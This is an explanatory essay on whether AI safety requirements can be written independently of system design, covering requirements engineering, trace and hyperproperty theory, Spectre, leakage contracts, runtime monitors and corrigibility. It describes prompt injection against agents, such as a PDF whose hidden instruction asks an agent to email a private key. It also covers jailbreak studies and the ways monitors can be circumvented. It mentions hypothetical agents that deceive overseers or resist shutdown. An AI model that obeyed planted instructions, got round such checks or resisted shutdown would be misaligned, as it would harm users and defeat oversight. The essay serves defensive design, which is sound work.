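# Can safety properties be specified independently of an AI system's architecture?

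## What it means to state a safety requirement without naming a design

A safety requirement for an AI system is a statement of what should be true in the world while people use the system. For example, a chatbot should give nobody working instructions for a nerve agent, and a company's software agent should move no money without permission. Companies write such requirements for their own products. Standards bodies and legislators write them for whole classes of products, whose designs vary widely and often change. Engineers therefore face a question older than modern AI. Can people word a safety requirement to fit any design, or is the wording meaningful or useful only once they know how the system works?

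A requirement is design-neutral if it doesn't mention how the system is built. A requirement is architecture-relative if it makes sense, or can be tested, only for systems with a certain structure. For example, a rule that a model's written reasoning must match its answer is architecture-relative, since some models write no reasoning.

### Requirements, specifications and the world

The vocabulary for this subject comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with working out what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field its standard scheme in 1997, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. A requirement, R, is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the world. Domain assumptions, K, are statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do at its boundary,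 where machine and world share events such as a pressed button or a sent message. The engineer has to find a K and an S from which R follows, a relation that *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives as

K, S ⊢ R

⊢ means that anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R with no further knowledge of the world. The implementation is whatever makes S true, such as program code, a neural network or wiring. Programmers can in principle work from S alone, without knowing why the customer wants it.

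*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as its worked example. The customer's requirement, R, is that the car comes to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control computer cannot move the car directly; it can only switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft. K describes how the motor, car and sensors behave: once the motor is on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds; the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it; after the motor goes off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts. S can then be very short: set the polarity upwards, start the motor, wait for the sensor, stop the motor. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, and R holds. If the car coasted 12 inches instead of 8, the same program would leave passengers a step of nearly four inches, and nobody could find the fault by reading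 the program.

Jackson holds that people can state requirements of this kind "entirely without reference to the machine". In a later account of the 1997 paper, Zave makes the stronger claim that requirements concern only the environment.

This freedom comes with a dependence on K, and a correct program can fail if K is false. Van Lamsweerde recounts in *From Worlds to Machines* that the braking logic of the Airbus A320 may have relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. The assumption is false when an aircraft aquaplanes, and a serious incident followed during a rainy landing at Warsaw.

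Machine learning complicates this because nobody writes the behaviour of a learned component line by line. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) applied the scheme to an automatic braking system and searched a driving simulator for scenes in which the car failed to brake for a pedestrian. They found failures involving children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They traced the failures in extreme fog to K, because the engineers had not settled the conditions the car was supposed to work in.

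### Three levels of design

"Architecture" has several meanings in AI, and a safety requirement can be independent of one but not another. Network architecture is the layout of a model's computation. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, while a diffusion model starts from noise and refines a whole output in steps. The training recipe is the data, objectives and training stages used to turn a network into a working model. System architecture is how builders connect one or more models to tools, memory, permissions, checks and people.

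*Parallax* (2026) sets out security principles for AI agents. The principles concern capabilities and actions, and they apply equally to language models, diffusion-based planners and designs that nobody has invented yet. They leave the network's design open, but they presuppose a system in which one component reasons and proposes actions and a separate component executes them.

Training recipes raise a different difficulty, because models given the same written principles can behave quite differently. *SIGMA* (2026) trains models on a list of principles, one of which is that the model must not undermine legitimate human oversight. The list has a blank for the model's name, so it isn't tied to a particular network. Whether a given recipe makes a model follow the principles has to be tested. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models under 56 jailbreak techniques, which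 are ways of getting round a model's refusals. It found that post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically weaken safety.

### One rule, three office agents

Suppose an office agent reads a company's mail and pays its invoices, under the rule that no payment above 1,000 euros leaves without the approval of a named person, the finance director. The case is realistic. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving an AI access to email, procurement and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

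The rule is a requirement in Jackson's sense. Its terms refer to payments, euros, a person and that person's consent, all of which exist independently of the agent's software. The company could build the agent in at least three ways.

In the direct-access design, one model reads the inbox and holds the bank login. In the checker design, the model can only propose payments, and a separate, conventional program holds the login and checks for a matching approval before releasing or refusing each payment. In the team design, one agent reads the mail, another matches invoices to purchase orders, a third collects approvals, and a fourth pays.

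| Design | Boundary drawn around | Specification S | Assumptions K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The model | Send no order above 1,000 euros unless a mail approving it has arrived under the finance director's name | Mail under the finance director's name comes from the finance director |
| Checker | The checking program | Release no proposal above 1,000 euros unless an approval on file matches its payee and sum | Only the finance director can put an approval on file; no payment reaches the bank by another route |
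| Team | The paying agent | Send no order above 1,000 euros unless the approvals agent has passed on an approval for it | The approvals agent passes on only approvals that the finance director gave; no other agent can use the login |

All of the designs also rely on the bank to move exactly the sum in the order. R is the same in every row, but the designs differ in what must be true outside the boundary, and therefore in how the rule can fail. A forged email defeats the direct-access design even if the model does what S requires. It does not affect the checker, which reads no email, but a copy of the bank login left in an old script would defeat the checker completely. Van Lamsweerde illustrates the general point with a car's handbrake. The driver might release it with a button or a spoken command, or the car might infer that the driver wants to start, and each option puts the line between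 machine and world in a different place.

Even when a design is finished, someone still has to choose where to draw the system's boundary. If the company draws it around the whole team, the builders must ensure that the approvals agent is reliable instead of assuming it. Jackson treated "machine" and "environment" as relative terms. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, for example, the programs that run on it are part of the environment. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, take the same view of AI. The system being assessed may be a model alone, or an agent with its scaffold (the program around a model that plans tasks and calls tools) and guardrails, and that combination can become one component of a larger system.

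Drawing the line around the checker has a major advantage: K then contains nothing about the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds a method on this. It treats the model as a procedure that may return any action from a fixed set of types, then proves in the verification language Dafny that the surrounding software lets through only what the policy permits. The paper applies the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and lists irreversible financial actions among the failures the method is meant to prevent. The proof holds for any network and training recipe, however capable or badly trained the model is, but it requires a particular system architecture around the model. It also rests on one large assumption, that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified interface, and it does not cover truthfulness, which depends on what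 the model's words mean.

### Four questions

People who ask whether safety can be independent of design may be asking whether they can state a requirement without naming a design, whether that requirement is sufficient, whether every design can meet it, or whether anyone can check it without looking inside the system. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next.

The invoice rule shows that a safety requirement can be stated without naming a design, but it is harder to state one that is sufficient to prevent harm. Jackson uses "payment" as an example of a word that means different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times. If the agent settles an invoice for 1,800 euros in two transfers of 900, it is unclear whether it has made a payment above 1,000 euros. The company can repair the rule by counting everything owed on one invoice as a single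 payment, still without naming a design. However, the repaired rule still permits other kinds of harm, such as a stream of small payments to a fraudster.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives a more general reason why a statement can be neutral but inadequate. It distinguishes a system that meets its intent from one that is safe. The paper treats alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, as a type of system requirement because it expresses what stakeholders want. Safety means keeping the system from harming its surroundings, and the harm may come from the intent itself as well as from a failure to carry it out. In one of the paper's examples, a system requirement for a self-driving car is that it take the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A corresponding safety requirement is that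 the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could satisfy the lane requirement every time and still cause a crash at every turn. Likewise, an office agent could fulfil the intent "pay suppliers promptly" while paying forged invoices, and the approval rule exists because of that hazard.

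Both of Khlaaf's sentences about the car are neutral about design, and both can serve as R. The lane requirement comes from asking people what they want, while the limit on disturbing others comes from asking what could go wrong when a system does it. Answering the second question usually takes some knowledge of the system, so a design can influence which safety requirements people think to write even when the wording doesn't reflect it. It also takes knowledge of the setting. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, that description belongs largely to K. A requirement that is neutral about design may therefore still have to be quite specific about use.

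A sufficient requirement may be impossible for any machine to meet in its surroundings. Jackson's lift customer asks that the lift cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. Engineers can easily formalise this, but no program can comply, because conventional lift equipment does not detect which passenger pressed which button or who got out. The direct-access design has the same problem if the company's mail system does not authenticate senders. If a forged approval looks identical to a real one in everything the model receives, training cannot help the model tell them apart. The solution is to change what reaches the machine, for example by having the finance director sign approvals cryptographically.

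Finally, a system may meet a requirement even if no one can show that it does. Perhaps the direct-access model would never pay without approval, whatever mail arrived. A year of correct payments would not establish that, since next year's mail may be unlike anything in the record. With the checker, an auditor can read the program or prove something about it, and then has only the assumptions left to check. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is checking whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R given K. Validation is checking whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the setting. A password system that works in an office may fail in a care home where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. Inspecting the program would not reveal the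 problem, because the program is identical in both places.

### The positions in outline

Defenders of neutral requirements start from Jackson's point that a requirement concerns the world. Requirements engineers say a problem statement has implementation bias if it needlessly suggests or excludes particular solutions. *Parallax* also makes a practical argument about AI, that developers have to redesign protections that depend on one reasoning architecture whenever that architecture changes. A rule about deleting files or moving money still applies after the change.

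On the relative view, a requirement that names no design is not enough, and a useful one must also constrain the design. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned, helpful agent will obey instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads, because it cannot distinguish them from legitimate ones. An attack that works only 5% of the time is still dangerous when one success can leak credentials. The paper therefore calls for minimum architectural requirements, with enforcement outside the model. Some who hold this view go further and argue that safety is a property of the whole system rather than the model, much as software engineers treat security and reliability.

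The mixed position accepts that separating problem from solution is worthwhile but doubts that anyone can do it completely. Easterbrook holds this position, noting that people who see a prototype think of new things to want, and that a customer who employs only Java programmers has a good reason to require Java. *A core ontology for requirements* finds Zave and Jackson's scheme incomplete on other grounds, since it does not cover all the beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations that stakeholders communicate.

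Recent evidence from practice suggests the same. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners and found that teams scope a need, build the agent, watch what it does and then revise its requirements, which gradually become criteria for judging its behaviour. But the interviews concern how teams arrive at requirements, not how they word them. A team that discovers while building an agent that it splits large invoices can still write a rule against splitting them that doesn't mention an agent.

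## What formal specification theory shows

Computer scientists have a theory of specifications that defines exactly what it means for a requirement to leave the design open. The invoice rule fits this theory easily. Secrecy is harder to fit, because a system can fully meet its specification and still reveal a secret.

### Properties as sets of traces

A trace is the record of one run of a system, written as a sequence of states or events. A payment system's trace might begin with an invoice arriving, the finance director approving it and a payment leaving. In this theory, a property is a set of traces, namely all the runs that somebody would accept. A system also corresponds to a set of traces, the runs it can produce. If T is the system's set and P is the property, the system satisfies the property when

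T ⊆ P

which means that every run the system can produce is acceptable.

The invoice rule becomes

P = { t : for every i, if t[i] is a payment above 1,000 euros, then for some j < i, t[j] is the finance director's approval of that payment }

where t[i] is event number i in the trace t. The formula mentions no model, checking program or team of agents. Each of those designs generates its own set T, and an engineer compares each T with the same P. For this to work, the traces have to record events that all the designs share. Payments at the bank and decisions by the director qualify. A message from an approvals agent does not, because only the team design produces one.

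Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". If a trace violates it, there is an identifiable point in the trace after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The invoice rule is a safety property because later approval can't undo an unapproved payment. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, every finite beginning of a trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "The company eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it, because the payment may still come later. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has permanently violated it.

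The technical meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one. For example, serving customers in order of arrival is a safety property, even though breaking that order harms nobody. The requirement that a machine eventually stops after the operator presses the button may protect lives, but it is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the company pays each approved invoice exactly once" combines "it never pays an invoice twice or without approval" with "it eventually pays each approved invoice". Their proof uses topology, but the argument can be given without it. For any property P, let S be the set of traces whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. S is a safety property and contains all of P. Let L be the set of all traces except those that are in S but not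 in P. The traces in both S and L are then exactly the traces in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

Safety and liveness properties require different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, the engineer finds a quantity that cannot decrease forever. These proofs depend on the system's design, even though the properties do not. For the checker, the preserved condition would concern a file of approvals, but for the direct-access design it would have to concern the inner workings of a neural network, and nobody knows how to write that condition.

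Trace properties also make it easier to leave the design open. A specification usually permits several behaviours, and programmers narrow them down as they build, which is called refinement. If all the runs T that a specification permits satisfy a property P (T ⊆ P), and an implementation has a smaller set of runs T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ⊆ P. Any trace property that engineers prove about the specification therefore holds for every implementation that refines it.

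### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the office agent can read the salary file and also writes to suppliers, and the company wants nothing in those letters to depend on anyone's salary. A letter that proposes payment on Friday may be innocent, or "Friday" may be a code for someone's salary. Nobody can tell from that run alone, because the answer depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different.

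In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formally defined a requirement of this kind, called noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose Computer Science Laboratory developed the theory, explains that one security domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards. In the original setting, users with high and low security clearances share a computer, and deleting every command from the high users should change nothing that the low users observe. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the 1982 paper, points out that Goguen and Meseguer separated the security policy, which defines the requirement, from the model, which describes the system. The definition of noninterference therefore did not depend on a particular system design, even in its original form.

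Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write the policy as a condition on the system's whole set of traces T: for every trace t in T, there must be a trace t′ in T with no high inputs and the same low events as t. Whether t is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce, so the policy can't be expressed as a set of acceptable traces. Clarkson and Schneider instead specify the set of acceptable systems. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H.

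Secrecy is not the only requirement that concerns more than one run. A service contract may promise a mean response time below one second over all runs, which allows a slow run if the others are fast enough. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about knowledge and robustness. One robustness requirement is that a small change in a photograph must not change an image classifier's answer, which involves comparing two runs of the classifier.

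Hyperproperties still involve only a system's inputs, outputs and intermediate steps at the chosen level of description. Clarkson and Schneider note that, if a system is modelled as a set of traces, every property of its behaviour is a hyperproperty by definition. Comparing runs therefore doesn't make a specification depend on architecture, but it makes checking harder, because an inspector who watches one run at a time may never see a violation.

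For some hyperproperties, a fixed number of runs is enough to expose any violation. Observational determinism, for example, requires that two runs that look the same to a low-clearance user at the start continue to look the same, so a single pair of runs can refute it. Clarkson and Schneider proved that whenever k runs are enough to refute a safety hyperproperty, engineers can check it as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the method to a larger class, which includes hyperproperties that require another run to exist, and shows that verification tools already in industrial use can handle this class.

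### The refinement paradox

Comparing runs also has a less obvious drawback. For example, a system may hold a secret bit h and output one bit, with a specification that allows it to output 0 or 1 whatever h is. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on h. The specification satisfies the policy, since both outputs are possible for either value of h. A programmer may then choose among the permitted behaviours.

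| System | Possible output if h = 0 | Possible output if h = 1 | What the output reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| Program that always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Program that outputs h | 0 | 1 | The secret |

The specification permits every run of the program that outputs h, so by the usual definition the program is a correct implementation, yet it always reveals the secret. Lamport and Schneider explain why. A hyperproperty that only forbids certain combinations of runs still holds after refinement, because removing runs cannot create a forbidden combination. But the policy on h also requires certain runs to exist: if the output can be 0 when h is 0, it must also be able to be 0 when h is 1. The program that outputs h has no run of the second kind, so an observer who sees 0 knows that h is 0.

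One response is that the specification is at fault. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes the computer scientist Bill Roscoe, who thought it would take sophistry to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. On this view, engineers should use only policies that still hold after refinement, such as observational determinism. This solves the problem, but it forbids any randomness that a low user could see, including harmless randomness from task scheduling.

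Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* keeps the permissive specification but changes the definition of a correct implementation, which must now reveal no more than its specification does. To define this precisely, Morgan adds to each program a "shadow", the set of values that the secret could still have as far as an observer can tell. Suppose the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program displays whether it is odd. If the display shows 1, the shadow shrinks to {1, 3}. If the program then overwrites the display with 0, the shadow remains {1, 3}, because the observer remembers the 1. If h is a secret bit, "output h" no longer implements "output 0 or 1", because it shrinks the shadow to a single value. Ordinary refinements that involve only visible data remain valid.

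Sets of traces also leave out probability. A program that outputs the secret bit h 99 times in 100, and the opposite bit otherwise, has the same possible runs as one that outputs a fair coin flip. It therefore satisfies the policy as worded, even though an observer could guess the secret with 99% accuracy. Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so a secrecy requirement for them has to limit how likely outputs are as well as which outputs are possible.

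### Spectre and the choice of what counts as visible

Morgan's repair works only if the specifier knows what the observer can see. In *The Shadow Knows*, the observer knows the program text and sees the visible variables after each step. Real observers may see more. In *Breaking the Model*, Clark, Stepney and Chivers describe a specification that outputs a set and a program that outputs the same items as a list. The order of the list may depend on something secret. Attackers have also extracted secrets by measuring how long a physical device takes and how much power it uses.

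The most important case of this kind became public in January 2018. The specification was the instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines for programmers what each processor instruction does to the machine's registers and memory. It leaves out how long instructions take so that manufacturers can make faster chips that still run old programs correctly.

Speculative execution is a way to make a chip faster. A program often reaches a branch whose direction depends on a value in main memory, which may take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive. The processor predicts the direction from past behaviour and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and restores its registers. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to use the discarded work to leak information.

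Their basic example is a program that receives a number x, checks that x is within the bounds of a list, reads entry x, and uses that entry to choose a location to read in a second table. The attacker first supplies valid numbers, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies an x far outside the list when the processor has to fetch the list's length from slow main memory. While waiting, the processor speculatively reads the byte at that position, which may be part of a password, and loads the matching location of the second table. When the length arrives, the processor undoes this work, but the loaded location stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times reads from the table to find the location that loads quickly, and works out the secret byte from it.

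Kocher and colleagues used attacks of this type to read the entire memory of a victim program, and wrote JavaScript that read data from the browser running it. They confirmed the vulnerability on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. The processors had followed the ISA, and had reversed errors in speculative work in the registers and memory that the ISA describes. Designers had assumed that, because of this reversal, the errors had no security implications.

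People can demand secrecy without naming a design. For example, "A program that can measure time must learn nothing about another program's secrets" mentions no cache or predictor. But it does mention measuring time, which somebody has to think of including. A neutral specification therefore depends on an earlier choice of observables, and people usually learn which ones matter by studying how particular designs work.

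The hardware alone cannot meet the demand either. In *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, Reineke (2026) describes a program that waits one second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false. This program leaks the secret on any reasonable processor. A program that multiplies an input by a secret may leak on one chip and not on another, because some chips multiply by zero faster. Programmers cannot tell from the ISA whether such a program will leak on a given chip, and manufacturers don't publish enough about their chips' internals for them to find out.

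### Leakage contracts

Kocher and colleagues called for instruction sets to state what a processor may and may not leak. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, worked out a way to do so. A contract assigns to each run of a program a list of observations, which are the facts that the hardware is allowed to reveal. Let C(p, s) be that list for program p with starting data s, and let A(p, s) be everything an attacker can measure on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and any starting data s and s′,

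if C(p, s) = C(p, s′), then A(p, s) = A(p, s′).

If two runs produce the same observations under the contract, the attacker must be unable to tell them apart. The programmer must ensure that secrets never affect those observations. When both conditions hold, that attacker cannot learn the secrets, and the programmer never has to think about caches.

Guarnieri and colleagues compared several contracts, which divide the work differently:

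| What the contract allows to leak | Hardware that satisfies it | What is left to the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A hypothetical ideal processor | Nothing |
| The program's path and the memory addresses it uses, in normal execution | A simple processor without speculation | Keep secrets out of branches and addresses |
| The same, on mispredicted paths as well | Speculative processors, with or without the proposed protections | Keep secrets out of branches and addresses even on paths that the program should never take |
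| Path, addresses and all values loaded in normal execution | Speculative processors with the proposed protections | Place bounds checks, so that untrusted code never loads a secret in normal execution |

The comparison showed that the protections hardware researchers had proposed against Spectre were enough to confine an untrusted program, such as code from a web page, to its own memory. They did not make existing cryptographic code safe, even if it followed the traditional rules against timing leaks. Such code still needed extra checks or instructions that block speculation.

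Reineke uses a toy processor to show how closely a contract can follow a design. Division takes 32 cycles, except that dividing by 0 or 1 takes one cycle. A contract that lets the whole divisor leak is correct for this chip but permits more leakage than necessary, since timing reveals only whether the divisor is one of those two values. A contract that lets only the dividend leak is wrong, because two runs with the same dividend and with divisors of 0 and 42 are indistinguishable under that contract but take different times.

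A contract describes only what an observer could exploit about a chip's design. It leaves out the size of the cache and how the predictor works, so one contract can cover many chips, including chips that nobody has designed yet. The contract still depends partly on architecture, because a clause about mispredicted paths would be pointless if processors never speculated. Opaque serial depth is a similar fix for AI, since it reduces a network's design to the length of the longest chain of computation that people cannot read.

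The method has had limited success on commercial hardware. According to Reineke, researchers have proved that some small open-source processors satisfy contracts, but the proof techniques do not yet scale to complex commercial chips, and the designs of those chips are secret. Outsiders test them by running pairs of inputs that a contract treats as identical and looking for measurable differences. These tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Each contract also assumes a particular attacker, so a contract that is sound against an attacker who measures timing may fail against one who measures power.

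### A demand that no design can meet

A specification can refer to the right observables and still be impossible to satisfy. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved Eric Brewer's conjecture, now called the CAP theorem, that a service that keeps data on several machines cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Consistency means that the machines behave like a single copy, so that a read returns the result of the latest completed write. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between the machines. All three requirements are defined in terms of requests, answers and messages, without prescribing how to build the service.

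Suppose a company keeps copies of its approvals register on servers in Lisbon and Riga, and the network between them fails. The finance director withdraws an approval in Lisbon. Availability requires the Lisbon server to confirm the withdrawal, although it cannot reach Riga. Somebody in Riga then asks whether the approval is valid, and availability requires the Riga server to answer. That server has received the same messages as it would have if nobody had withdrawn the approval, so it answers that the approval is valid, which violates consistency. The proof assumes nothing about the servers' internal design, so it holds whatever software they run.

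Consistency is a safety property and availability is a liveness property. Each is easy to achieve alone, since a service can be perfectly consistent by never answering, or perfectly available by always giving the same answer. The impossibility comes from requiring both, so reviewing the requirements one at a time would not reveal it.

The theorem applies to designs that spread data over machines linked by an unreliable network. It does not cover a company that keeps its register on one machine in Lisbon, although the Riga office then gets no answer when the link fails. Gilbert and Lynch also showed that giving the machines clocks does not remove the impossibility when messages can be lost. Clocks do allow a service to be consistent whenever all messages arrive and to give possibly outdated answers only when some are lost. The realistic response is therefore to weaken the requirement, and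 someone has to decide which guarantee to relax. For payment approvals, refusing to answer is probably better than approving a payment that the director has stopped.

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of traces also sets limits on enforcement. In 2000 Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a running system and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has access to a single run, so it cannot enforce noninterference, which depends on what would have happened in other runs. Its decision to halt is based only on what has happened so far, so it also cannot enforce a requirement that something will happen eventually.

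The invoice rule passes this test because a monitor can detect a payment order and check for an earlier approval. A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce only safety properties, but it can't enforce all of them. For example, "The company pays every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, but halting the system cannot make the company pay.

Designers can sometimes replace a requirement that a monitor cannot enforce with a stricter one that it can. Clarkson and Schneider mention the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. This safety property keeps the file's contents off the network, but it also blocks every harmless message the system might have sent afterwards.

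A monitor is useful only if the system cannot get round it. James Anderson's 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices against a record of what that program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, invoked on every attempt, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These requirements constrain the structure of the system but not the kind of program being monitored, so they suit a neural network as well as they suited the software of 1972. They do, however, rule out a design in which the model itself holds the bank login.

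*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* applies Anderson's idea to AI agents. It argues that planted instructions succeed because a model receives commands and data as one stream of text, with no unforgeable mark of where each part came from, and that training alone can never guarantee their separation. Engineers addressed the same weakness in databases by sending commands and data through separate channels. The paper's proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that an attacker can always find text that gets past a learned boundary. That assumption is not needed when a forged approval looks identical to a real one.

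The proposed design, Trinity, lets the model suggest actions only from a finite list. A conventional program checks each suggestion against a written policy, and a trusted component carries out the permitted ones. Data also carry labels such as "confidential", and the program blocks any transfer to a less trusted destination unless someone has explicitly released the data. In the paper's example, a PDF contains a hidden instruction to email a private key to an attacker. The model may propose the email, but the program blocks it because of the key's label. The labels are a finer version of the rule against writing to the network after reading a file, and they can also block legitimate work. The paper sets targets of fewer than 5% wrongly blocked actions and a loss of less than 10% in completed tasks.

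Critics object that such boundaries cover only what people can write as a rule. The paper largely concedes this. It claims to secure authorisation, meaning that the agent takes no action the policy denies, but not to prevent all harm. An agent with permission to send email can still send a cruel or false message. The paper also accepts that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe, and replies that Trinity needs only to enforce policies that people have specified. That is a fair defence of the gate, but the objection still applies to requirements such as honesty, which nobody knows how to express as a test that a conventional program could run on an outgoing message. A company could add a second model to the gate to judge messages, but an attacker could try to deceive that model too.

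## Alignment requirements about behaviour and about internals

A rule about payments concerns only what an AI system does. A requirement to be honest also concerns what goes on inside the system, because people usually call a speaker dishonest only if the speaker knows that the statement is false. Alignment researchers set both types of requirement, and the first is much easier to state without referring to the system's design.

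### Four kinds of requirement

Alignment requirements fall into four kinds, which the office agent can illustrate.

| Kind | Example | Test | Behavioural or internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outcomes | No payment above 1,000 euros leaves without the finance director's approval | Compare the bank's records with the director's approvals | Behavioural |
| Conduct in situations that may never arise | If the director orders the agent to shut down, it does so and makes no attempt to block the order | Stage the order many times in varied settings | Behavioural |
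| Reasons behind conduct | The agent never deceives the director to get a payment approved | Vary what the agent gains from a false report and see whether its reports change, or look inside it for information that contradicts the report | Internal in the everyday sense, though some definitions make it behavioural |
| Openness to inspection | An auditor can find out why the agent made any given payment | Plant a known cause, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice, and see whether the auditor finds it | Internal |

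The shutdown rule is behavioural even if nobody ever gives the order. A behavioural property covers every input a system could receive, so an agent that would ignore the order already breaks the rule, although nobody could tell this from its record. Openness to inspection is an internal property because two agents could make the same payments while an auditor can follow the workings of only one.

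In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues similarly separate an AI system's internal features, such as interpretability, from the effects that the system and its surroundings have on each other. An operator's ability to halt or correct the system belongs to the second group. They also observe that safety research usually studies a problem together with one type of AI, for example interruptibility in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A requirement developed for one type of system may contain unstated assumptions about that type.

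### Two systems that behave identically

Suppose systems A and B give the same response to every possible sequence of inputs, or the same probability of each response if chance is involved. Let b(A) be A's complete pattern of responses. A requirement R is behavioural if b(A) alone settles whether A meets it. It follows that

if b(A) = b(B), then A meets R exactly when B meets R.

No behavioural rule can separate the two systems. Hyperproperties are no exception, because b(A) includes every run that they might compare.

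The argument is valid by definition, so the dispute is over whether an alignment requirement should ever distinguish between systems that would behave identically. One view is that it should not, because if two office agents would respond the same way to every email, bribe and shutdown order, a company seems to have no reason to trust one more than the other.

Imagine a program that receives 20 yes-or-no facts about a company's unpaid invoices and names the invoice to pay first. It searches the possible orders of payment for the one with the lowest total late fees. A second program looks up the answer in a table, made by running the first program on all 1,048,576 combinations of facts. The two programs behave identically, if running time doesn't count as behaviour, so a rule against paying unapproved invoices holds for both or for neither. But a rule that the program must choose in order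 to save the company money seems to fit only the first program, since the second compares no fees when it runs.

Nobody could build such a table for a language model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table covering only 20-token prompts would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows. But developers do train networks to imitate the outputs of other systems, and a network that matches a planning program on every test raises the same question in a milder form.

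Those who think the difference matters reply that the two programs may not keep giving the same answers. Suppose the late fees are part of the search program's code. If an engineer updates one fee, the search program changes every choice that the fee affects, while the table gives the old answers until somebody rebuilds it. If the engineer accidentally reverses the comparison, the search program picks the most expensive order every time, whereas a mistake in one row of the table spoils one answer. The programs' answers can also differ when a company copies them to a branch with different suppliers. An auditor can find the search program's aim in a few lines of code, but would find only a million answers in the table. Companies retrain and modify AI models all the time, so these differences can matter in practice.

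A defender of behavioural rules can answer that people can specify these differences as behaviour too. Let M be a list of changes that somebody might make to a system, and let m(A) be system A after change m. The stronger requirement is that

for every m in M, b(m(A)) satisfies R.

This works well for changes that people can describe without referring to the system's internals. The rule "after the company issues a new list of fees and its engineers install it, the agent must follow the new list" applies to both programs. But a rule that begins "after somebody reverses the comparison" can't be applied to the table, and one that begins "after a change to 1% of the network's weights" can't be applied to either program. The defender has shown that a behavioural rule can cover modification, but often only if its list of modifications depends on the architecture.

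Requirements about inspection can also be written without naming a design. A company could require that an auditor with full access be able to predict within a week how the agent will treat a new type of invoice. This tests what the auditor can do, although the auditor will probably have to look inside the agent to pass.

### What the shutdown theorems assume

Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for a "corrigible" agent in 2015. Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: the agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

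Elliott Thornley's 2024 version is narrower. The agent should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. These conditions don't refer to any network or training method, but the third applies only to a system that has goals, whereas the first could apply even to a coffee machine.

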